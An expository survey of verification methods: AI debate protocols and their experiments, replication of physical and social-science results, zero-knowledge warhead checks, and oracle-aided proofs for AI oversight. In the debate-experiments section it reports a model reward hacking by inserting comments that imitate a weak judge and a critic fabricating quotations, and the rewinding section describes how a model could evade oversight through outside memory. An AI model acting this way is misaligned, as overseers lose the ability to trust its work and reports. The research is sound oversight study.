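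Their own design pays two provers for every job. If the reports match, each prover gets a modest fee. If they differ, the referee runs the search and pays the winner a much larger sum and the loser nothing. Two provers who agree to submit the same made-up answer would each do better by secretly submitting the true one, so neither can rely on the other. Kong and colleagues prove that honest work is then the only stable outcome, and the referee normally only has to compare two reports. The proof assumes that the provers can't make a binding deal to share the money afterwards. The design also fails if one person owns both provers, as does the scheme that Eisele and colleagues reviewed.

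### Debate between AI systems

Refereed delegation works only for programs, because the referee has to run the disputed step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a human judge settle the dispute instead. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. Irving et al. hope that the systems learn to be honest, even on questions too hard for the judge, because an opponent would expose a lie.

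One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. When asked to split her total, she says 15 lie between 1 and 50 and 11 between 51 and 100. Bob knows the second count should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice then has to split the 11 between two smaller ranges, and at least one of the new counts must be too large. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, for instance that 91 is prime. The judge could not have counted the primes, but can check that 91 is divisible by 7.

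Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. The judge can be an ordinary polynomial-time program. A single prover can do as much with Shamir's protocol, but debate needs no polynomials, and it can use a person's opinions as steps. (A later section explains why single-prover proofs generally can't.)

A judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, the judge reads the 30 bits of Bob's message, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, 33 bits in all. Bob's single objection replaces the 30 rounds of the search, but he has to examine everything Alice wrote.

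Perfect play may be beyond any real system, because an honest debater might have to search through every possible argument to answer a clever lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* for questions whose whole answer can be written out as steps that a person could judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their example, an AI system drafts a legal contract, and a person has to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. But the drafting system must justify every sentence in full beforehand.

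### Obfuscated arguments

Spelling out only the part of an argument that the opponent challenges, as Alice does with the primes, would take less work. But Bob could always find her false number by counting, and he may have no such method for finding a false claim in an argument about, say, the safety of a design.

Beth Barnes described the resulting difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in 2020. A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a thousand plausible subclaims. At least one is false, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but has to identify a false subclaim. If there is only one, a guess is right one time in a thousand. The referee can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a winning reply, because it would also defeat a long argument that is correct. The problem arose in Barnes's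 experiments without anyone planning it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
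4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong. If she has hidden a flaw in her argument so well that she can't find it herself, she also can't tell which of Bob's probabilities are too high. Her guesses are then no better than coin tosses, so she gains nothing on average from a false argument.

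An honest prover can also lose with a true argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. If a conclusion needs all nine of its independent steps to be right, and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 39% likely. If it instead needs a majority of nine independent pieces of evidence to hold, each 90% likely, it is 99.9% likely. An honest prover can count on winning only with *stable* arguments like the second, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

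| Protocol | What the theorem assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Debaters with unlimited computing power, perfect play, and a reliable judge | Correct answers to every problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | A complete written argument whose steps people can judge | An honest debater wins with little more work than solving the problem takes, and a fixed number of human judgements |
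| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | For true claims, a stable argument that the prover can find; for false claims, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover | An honest prover wins with a true claim; an honest estimator wins on average against a false one |

In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for non-specialists, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She thought the difficulty was always to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. How much that matters depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which nobody knows. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that a judge may find it hard to tell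 whether several pieces of evidence are independent. Nine pieces from the same source may be worth little more than one.

### Experiments with debate

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without help and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose which pixels to show it. Over the next six years, debate helped mostly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

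Many of these studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy can be easy to beat. In one experiment described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

Newer studies test debate without hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical topics. Each question had two possible answers, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference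 (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation, though a tentative one because it is based on only five pairs of models. One model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Criticism helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference.

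Debate was meant as a training method, however, and a judge that copes with ordinary arguments may fail against a model trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model to solve mathematics problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such comments, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

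When the team trained the model to act as a critic too, with a reward for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

With no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When the team used an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solutions it was attacking. With this judge, letting the other side reply improved the results, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests with untrained debaters.

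### Does truth have the advantage?

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a story, while an opponent needs to find only one mistake. The claim is a theorem in refereed delegation, because a false output always leads to a false step that the referee can recognise. Whether it holds with human or AI judges has to be tested by experiment.

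Some results support the claim. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they believed, although a model's beliefs may be false. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, models told to give wrong answers gradually stopped doing so during training and solved the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

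Other results count against it. Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic made slow progress, even though a separate test showed the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. Recognising a correct solution was therefore a different skill from showing a weaker judge that it was correct.

Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges discussed a debate among themselves, a majority could lead the others to abandon a correct answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

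The honest side's advantage therefore seems to depend on whether it can find the point on which a debate ends, and whether the judge can check that point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI to do research. The models must not have held back winning arguments during training, the protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, and the human judgements at the end must be reliable enough. Even then, debate would only limit how often the system is wrong, so the safety case covers only work in which a few wrong answers do little harm.

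## Can a third party re-derive the result of a physical experiment?

When two provers disagree about an experiment, a referee can run it herself to see who was right, provided it gives the same result every time. Few physical measurements do, and some experiments happen only once.

A third party who doubts a measurement can re-analyse the recorded data, repeat the experiment to collect new data, or compute from theory what the experiment should have found. These checks expose different mistakes, although people often call all of them "reproducing" a result.

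| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysing the same data | Coding errors and doubtful choices in the analysis | Whether the instrument worked and the data are genuine |
| Repeating the measurement | Faulty apparatus or a chance result | Whether both experiments share a mistake |
| Computing the expected outcome | A wrong theory or a wrong prediction | Whether a mismatch is the experiment's fault instead |

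According to the Center for Open Science, re-analysis gave exactly the published result for only about half of the claims checked in SCORE, a large project on the reliability of the social and behavioural sciences. Re-analysis should be the easiest of these checks, because it is an ordinary rerun of a computation. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that most results come out the same when the data and code are available, but that most papers don't share them.

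When a measurement and a prediction disagree, the prediction can be the one at fault, as happened with the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and by 2021 its measured strength differed from the accepted prediction by about four times the combined error. Some physicists hoped that an unknown particle was responsible. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, which reached a precision of 127 parts per billion. The measured value had barely changed, but in 2025 theorists adopted a prediction based on a different method of calculation, and the gap disappeared.

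### When two laboratories disagree

No accepted theory predicts the gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of the attraction between masses, so physicists can only measure it again. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures in France published a value of (6.67554 ± 0.00016) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² in 2013. It later shipped the instrument to NIST, the American standards laboratory, where Stephan Schlamminger's team repeated the measurement. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the new result, published in April 2026, as (6.67387 ± 0.00038) × 10⁻¹¹ in the same units.

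The number after ± is the standard error. If a laboratory has estimated it correctly, the result lies within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time. To compare two independent results, one combines their errors:

√(0.00016² + 0.00038²) ≈ 0.00041

The two results differ by 0.00167, about four times the combined error. Two honest laboratories with correctly estimated errors would differ by more than twice the combined error about one time in 20, more than three times about one in 370, and more than four times about one in 16,000. The gap is therefore strong evidence that at least one laboratory overlooked something, but not that anyone was dishonest.

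Schlamminger, Gundlach and Newman (2015), in *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time*, collected 35 years of earlier results, which allow the same comparison with other laboratories:

| Laboratory | Result | Difference from NIST | Difference ÷ combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement Standards Laboratory, New Zealand | 6.67387 ± 0.00027 | 0 | 0 |
| University of Washington | 6.67426 ± 0.00009 | 0.00039 | 1.0 |
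| University of Florence | 6.67191 ± 0.00099 | 0.00196 | 1.8 |
| JILA, Colorado | 6.67234 ± 0.00014 | 0.00153 | 3.8 |
| BIPM, France | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 | 0.00167 | 4.1 |

The Florence result is the furthest from NIST's, but the two are compatible because Florence's stated error is so large. A laboratory can agree with almost all the others by claiming very little precision. It could also agree with them by inventing a number near the middle of the published values.

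Some disagreement is normal when there are many results to compare. Sixteen measurements make 120 pairs, and five or six of those pairs should differ by more than twice their combined error by chance. But the JILA and BIPM results differ by 15 times their combined error, which is too much to be due to chance. Schlamminger and colleagues cautioned that overlooked errors might account for much or all of the apparent variation in G.

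BIPM had already repeated its own work. It built two instruments, used two methods on each, and got 6.67559 in 2001 and 6.67554 in 2013. *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance* points out that these results agreed with each other but not with other laboratories' results. Moving the second instrument to a new building, with a new team, revealed a problem that repetition in France had not, but did not settle its cause. The team also found a small twisting force caused by leftover gas and slight temperature differences in the vacuum chamber. Schlamminger told The Debrief that nobody knows how much this force affected the French result, because little is known about the temperatures in that laboratory.

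### A large replication project

In many fields, researchers ask whether an effect exists at all, and they disagree about what counts as finding it again. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 as part of SCORE, and reported the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

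For about half of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The team also applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate depended heavily on the choice:

| Criterion for success | Papers that met it |
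|---|---|
| The original effect lies within the replication's margin of error | 28.6% |
| The replication finds a significant effect in the same direction | 49.3% |
| The original and new data together show a significant effect | 74.8% |

Under the strictest of these criteria, a replication fails if the effect is real but much smaller than first reported. The most generous one includes the original data, so a strong original result can make up for a weak replication.

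Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong. The second team may have been unlucky, made a mistake, or changed something that mattered. For example, a 2009 study of American voters might have asked about President Obama. Anyone repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and a critic can blame that choice if the result differs.

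Replications are also more likely to miss a real effect by chance than the figure of 99.6% suggests. That figure applies only if the effect is as large as the published one, and published effects tend to be overstated because journals favour striking results. With 545 observations, the median in the replications, a study would detect a real correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed small but real effects, although anyone who relied on the published sizes would still have been misled.

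Kane and Kimmelman (2021) raise a different objection, about a similar project in cancer research, in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* They compare early laboratory research to a diagnostic test that selects ideas for clinical trials. The replications suggest that many of the selected findings don't hold up, but judging the test as a whole also requires knowing how often its rejections are correct.

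A successful replication can mislead too. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, researchers can find the same effect in both and misinterpret it the same way, much as two runs of a program can share a bug.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Even ordinary laboratory work can be hard to repeat. Errington, Denis and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed 50 (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). The data they needed to plan the repeats were public for only four of the 193.

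Other experiments depend on a machine that no longer runs. The CDF detector recorded particle collisions at Fermilab's Tevatron, which closed in 2011. Its latest value for the mass of the W boson, a particle involved in radioactive decay, differs from the theoretical prediction by 7.2 times the combined error, according to *Status of the W boson mass* (2025). Physicists can still measure the same mass with another detector. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports a value from CERN that is similarly precise, agrees with theory and disagrees with CDF's. This makes an error at CDF more likely but doesn't show where it is, though an independent re-analysis of CDF's stored data might.

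A one-time event can be checked independently only if separate detectors are running when it happens. In September 2015, LIGO's two detectors, about 3,000 kilometres apart in the United States, recorded the same gravitational wave within seven milliseconds of each other. The wave came from the merger of two black holes, so nobody could repeat the event. A passing lorry or a loose cable would hardly have produced matching signals at both sites, but a person with access to both could have. In 2010, a small group at LIGO secretly added a fake signal to test the analysts, who found it and drafted a paper before learning it was fake.

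Some tests use up the sample, so anti-doping laboratories split an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles and keep one for a second test. The second test is a reliable check only if nobody can open the bottles undetected. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced the contents with clean urine.

*Blind analysis* guards against bias in honest scientists. People tend to look hard for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop looking once it matches what they expected. Schlamminger therefore asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. NIST recounts that Schlamminger nearly opened it in 2022, then realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. Since he didn't know the result, he couldn't adjust the correction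 to match the French value. He opened the envelope in July 2024. The team then analysed the data for almost two more years, and blinding could not protect any choices they made in that time from bias.

An instrument can number and sign each reading as it records it, and the laboratory can publish a hash of the readings before anyone analyses them. A third party who re-analyses the data can then tell whether anyone altered or deleted readings after that point. The signatures don't show whether the instrument was working or what it was measuring.

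### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Sometimes a third party could analyse the data easily, but the owner can't let anyone see them. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector needs evidence that each object is a real warhead, but the host country wants to keep the design secret. One solution is an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the object and displays only "valid" or "invalid". However, either side could rig the machine, the host to approve fakes or the inspector to record secrets.

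In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a measurement that never records the secret. It compares each inspected object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. Detectors behind each object contain tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them.

1. The two sides agree on a target, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what each detector would show with no object in the way.
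2. In private, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of the warhead's image. If the warhead would let through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles at one position, the host puts 700 bubbles in that detector beforehand.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. They turn on the neutron source and count the bubbles.

If the objects match and the host is honest, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles. The inspector could have predicted that result, so she learns nothing about the design from it. Random variation doesn't help her either, because counts with an average of 1,000 typically vary by about 32, however the bubbles are split between preloaded and new. But if a fake lets through enough neutrons to create 500 bubbles in a detector where the real warhead would create 300, that detector shows about 1,200, far outside the normal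 variation.

A dishonest host could prepare detectors that match the fake. But with one reference and one fake, the inspector places those detectors behind the wrong object half the time, and both objects then give the wrong counts. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate a host's chance of passing with fakes when the test can err. Suppose there are ten objects, and a mismatch passes the test 10% of the time. A host with nine fakes and nine sets of detectors to match has a 10% chance that all of them end up in the right places. If they don't, the host still has a 10% chance of passing, so its total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% per round.

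Another test of the method used patterns of steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a cover, with seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles. When the patterns matched, the counts varied randomly around the target. The test clearly detected each of three changes: swapping left and right, adding a steel cube and removing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation as large as the one observed 1.3% of the time, so the verdict would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed.

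The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later method that also compares isotopes, the different forms of an element. This matters because a fake could have the right shape but the wrong kind of plutonium.

The protocol shows only that two objects match, so the inspector needs other evidence that the reference is real. She could, for instance, choose it herself from warheads mounted on active missiles. The design stays secret only if the host prepares the detectors correctly. If the host cheats or makes a mistake, a pattern in the counts may reveal part of the design, so the host has a further reason to be honest.

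### When nobody can compute the prediction

Testing a theory normally means computing what it predicts and comparing that with an experiment. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, Aharonov and Vazirani (2012) argue that this method breaks down for complex quantum systems. A full description of 500 qubits takes 2⁵⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are particles in the universe. If quantum computers are exponentially faster than ordinary ones, no shortcut lets an ordinary computer predict every such system's behaviour in a reasonable time. A quantum computer could, but trusting its answer would mean assuming the theory being tested.

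Physicists have confirmed some predictions of quantum mechanics to one part in 10¹², but only for systems simple enough to calculate. The theory could be almost perfect for a few particles and still fail for large, complex systems.

Factoring avoids this problem. Nobody can predict which factors Shor's algorithm will find for a large, well-chosen number, but the theory predicts that they will multiply to give that number, and anyone can check that. *Interactive Proofs for Quantum Computations* objects that it is hard to say exactly which parts of quantum mechanics a successful factoring would confirm. Also, most quantum experiments don't produce an answer that is so easy to check.

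Aharonov and Vazirani therefore propose replacing the single prediction with an interactive proof in which the quantum system is the prover. The experimenter runs a series of experiments, some chosen at random, and checks whether the results fit together as the theory requires, without having to predict any one of them. If the results fail the checks, either she prepared the system wrongly or quantum mechanics is false.

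Sum-check lets a prover convince an ordinary computer of any result that a quantum computer could reach. But an honest prover would have to solve counting problems that are probably too hard for any physical system, even a quantum computer. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban found a protocol in which the prover needs only a quantum computer, provided that the experimenter can store and manipulate three qubits and exchange them with the system being tested, which acts as the prover. She has to trust quantum mechanics for her three qubits, a scale at which physicists have tested it very precisely, and can then test it on systems far too large to simulate. The proof also assumes that the large system fits the general mathematical framework of quantum mechanics, though it may have lost much of its quantum behaviour. The protocol could therefore detect a large system that departs from the predictions while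 staying within that framework, but its guarantee doesn't cover a system outside it.

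## Can a proof cover steps that consult an experiment or a person?

A company that wants to sell an AI-designed drug candidate has to convince the buyer that the molecule has the properties it claims. Part of the evidence comes from an *assay*, a laboratory test that measures a property such as toxicity. Chiesa and colleagues use this as an example of *oracle-aided computation*. A program D receives the molecule w and the claimed properties x, and at some steps it sends a question to an oracle f, which here is the laboratory. If the answers support the claim, D accepts by returning 1. The prover's claim is therefore

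Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

Both sides can query the oracle but cannot inspect it. The oracle is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. Real laboratories and physicians only approximate this, since measurements vary and people change their minds.

### Why polynomials don't help

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. The verifier can do this for ordinary logical steps because their formulas also accept numbers other than 0 and 1, but a laboratory test has no such formula.

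Suppose four molecules differ in two features, a and b, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0), and the test is positive when exactly one feature is present. The polynomial a + b − 2ab gives the right result for all four molecules, and at a = 5, b = 3 it equals −22. The laboratory can't confirm that value, because no molecule corresponds to a = 5. The verifier can work it out only from the real results:

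8f(0,0) − 12f(0,1) − 10f(1,0) + 15f(1,1) = −22

An error in any of the four results would change the total, so the verifier needs all of them. With 30 features instead of two, it would need about a billion. It could ask the prover for the value, but it could not check the reply.

A proof system *relativises* if it still works when the prover and verifier can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem, that a single prover can prove any result in PSPACE, does not relativise. Debate does, because the judge can ask the oracle a disputed question directly. However, debate assumes that one of the two provers argues for the truth.

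In 2025 Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The verifier in AI safety is often a person, and people resemble oracles because one can ask them questions but can't write out their judgement as a circuit. Irving noted that he had not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and that somebody might find a useful exception, which could be good news because non-relativising methods are often more powerful. He also excluded cases where a stronger verifier, such as a program, can replace the person, and cautioned that a result that relativises may still be of no practical use. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition, which matter for problems such as obfuscated arguments.

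### When every answer matters

A single prover can avoid the trouble with polynomials by writing down the oracle's answers and treating them as inputs. A succinct proof can then show that the program gives the claimed output if those answers are right, but the verifier still has to find out whether they are.

Suppose a laboratory tests a million compounds, and a program reports whether the number of positive results is odd or even. Changing any one result changes the output. A dishonest prover can reverse the result for one compound, chosen at random, and otherwise follow the protocol honestly. Its messages are then the same as an honest prover would send if the reversed result were real, so they don't reveal the change. The verifier can detect it only by retesting that compound. Retesting 10,000 compounds gives the verifier a 1% chance of catching the prover, and a 50% chance requires retesting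 500,000.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no cleverer protocol avoids this in general. In the ROM, or "random oracle model", the oracle is a function chosen at random. Some computations of t steps force the verifier to ask this oracle a number of questions proportional to t, even if the two sides exchange many messages and the verifier has plenty of time for other work. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because a prover can cheat with hardly more work than being honest takes.

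Barbara and colleagues proved a similar limit for claims that something exists, such as a molecule that passes all t tests. For some of these claims, the prover must send a number of bits proportional to t, even if the verifier can ask many more than t questions.

These theorems show that no quick check works for every oracle-aided computation. A quick check may still exist if the computation tolerates some wrong answers, or if the oracle provides more than just answers.

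### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The odd-or-even program isn't ε-robust for any useful ε, but a majority vote can be. If 600,000 of the million compounds test positive, a prover has to falsify at least 100,000 results to hide that majority, so ε is about 0.1.

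For robust computations, a single prover is enough:

1. The prover runs the program, records every question with its answer, and sends the root of a Merkle tree built over the record.
2. Using Kilian's argument, it proves that it has a record with this root, and that the program asks these questions and reaches the claimed output when it receives these answers.
3. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
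4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

With ε = 0.1, the verifier asks 20 questions instead of a million. If the claimed output is false, more than a tenth of the recorded answers must be false, so the chance that all 20 checks miss them is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 60 checks, the chance is at most about 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues also describe a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work, and that work grows with the number of questions in the computation.

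Robustness is hard to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the result of one test determines which of two series of tests the laboratory runs next. A prover can lie about the first test, report every later result truthfully, and still reach a false conclusion. A program like this isn't robust, even if it includes a million questions and ends with a majority vote.

The computation doesn't have to be robust if the oracle has enough structure. When the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and the verifier can ask for its value at points such as a = 5, the protocol needs only one question. A database owner can make this possible by extending the entries to a polynomial and answering questions about it, but a physician can't extend a judgement in this way.

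### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs an AI model on its own machine can save the model's state and restore it later, which erases the model's record of anything that happened in between. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to check robust computations more efficiently.

In their protocol, rewinding replaces the Merkle tree. The prover computes an encoded record of the computation but neither sends nor hashes it. The verifier then saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, and restores the state before asking for another. A prover that knew all the questions could make up consistent answers, but here each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question. This binds the prover as tightly as if it had written down the whole record beforehand.

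The protocol is sound without any cryptographic assumption, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI systems are helping to find weaknesses in such assumptions. The prover is also faster. Since a dishonest prover can't retry in private, the team accepts a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance that cheating succeeds, and can therefore use smaller numbers throughout. When they replaced the cryptography in Flock, a fast proof system for ordinary computations, with rewinding, the prover ran about twice as fast.

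To test the protocol on an oracle, they used the same kind of classifier as the 2018 debate experiment, which guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation shows the classifier many different sets of six pixels from one image, and reports whether more than half of its guesses name a given digit. The table gives the typical cost of checking the result:

| Guesses in the computation | Guesses the verifier checked | Verifier's time compared with running the whole computation |
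|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| about 4 million | 76 | 1.2 times as long |
| about 17 million | 78 | 0.4 times as long |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of checks hardly changed because ε stayed close to 0.3. The times would be different with a real laboratory or physician, because in the experiment both the verifier and the full computation looked up the classifier's guesses in a ready-made table, which takes almost no time. With a slow oracle, checking 80 answers would take less time than running the full computation even at much smaller sizes. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation itself, mostly for arithmetic on the encoded record.

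Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They chose 50 images with a majority clear enough to make the computation robust. They point out that a verifier could estimate the result of a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about 80 guesses. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and the experiment tested neither. The verifier also has to know ε to decide how many answers to check, but the team calculated ε from the complete set of guesses, which would be impractical for a verifier to collect.

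The guarantee fails if the model keeps any memory that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, a model could save each question to an outside disk and read it back after the verifier rewinds the model. A real oracle could also hold this memory, since a physician remembers earlier conversations and a website can store messages. The mathematical definition rules this out by making the oracle a fixed function. Rewinding is also of little use to customers who reach a model over the internet, because the provider controls the machine.

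### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues change the oracle instead of restricting the computation. Their oracle adds a *digital signature* to each answer, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature covers the question as well as the answer, so a prover can't take a good result for one molecule and attach it to another.

The prover runs the program and keeps every question, answer and signature. It then gives an ordinary succinct proof that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the answers lead the program to the claimed output. Checking a signature is just a calculation, so the proof contains no step that consults the oracle. The verifier needs the laboratory's public key but doesn't have to ask the laboratory about the compounds.

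This works even for the odd-or-even program, because inserting one false answer among the million would require forging a signature. Barbara and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to oracles whose answers carry no proof of where they came from.

The verifier now has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. Physicians can sign their own judgements, and a laboratory can sign its own results. For a database or an AI model, tamper-resistant hardware can look up or compute the answer and sign it. A prover that bribes the laboratory can produce a valid proof of a false claim. An honest laboratory can also sign a wrong result if its equipment is faulty or somebody mislabels the sample.

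A prover can also exploit tests whose results vary. If an assay sometimes passes a bad molecule, the prover can order it five times, receive five genuine signatures, and put only the favourable result in the record. In Chiesa and colleagues' scheme, the signer always returns the same signed answer to a repeated question. A real laboratory would have to track what it had already tested and either refuse to issue a second result or include all earlier results with each new one.

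### Keeping the data secret

The seller of a drug candidate may not want the buyer to learn the molecule's structure before paying for it. The seller can't hand over a sample for testing, because chemists could work out the structure from it. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the buyer of a claim about the molecule without revealing anything else.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method can provide such proofs for every oracle-aided computation, even if the verifier has more time than the computation takes. They imagine a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test, where a fair coin flip decides each result. With 40 tests, the table has 2⁴⁰ rows, about a trillion. The seller claims to know a molecule that passes all 40 tests.

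Each molecule has a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing them all, so on average one molecule does, but there is a 37% chance that none does. In that case, a dishonest seller can try the following:

1. The seller picks a molecule at random.
2. The seller runs the honest prover's program, but tells it that this molecule passed every test.
3. The seller sends the buyer whatever messages the program produces.

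An honest seller would send exactly these messages if the molecule really had passed. The buyer can consult the real laboratory, but its answers differ from the seller's account only for that one molecule, so a buyer who never asks about it will accept the false claim. In a sound protocol, the buyer must therefore nearly always ask about it, even when the seller is honest, because the messages look the same. But the buyer has to know which molecule it is to ask about it, so any sound protocol for this claim reveals the secret.

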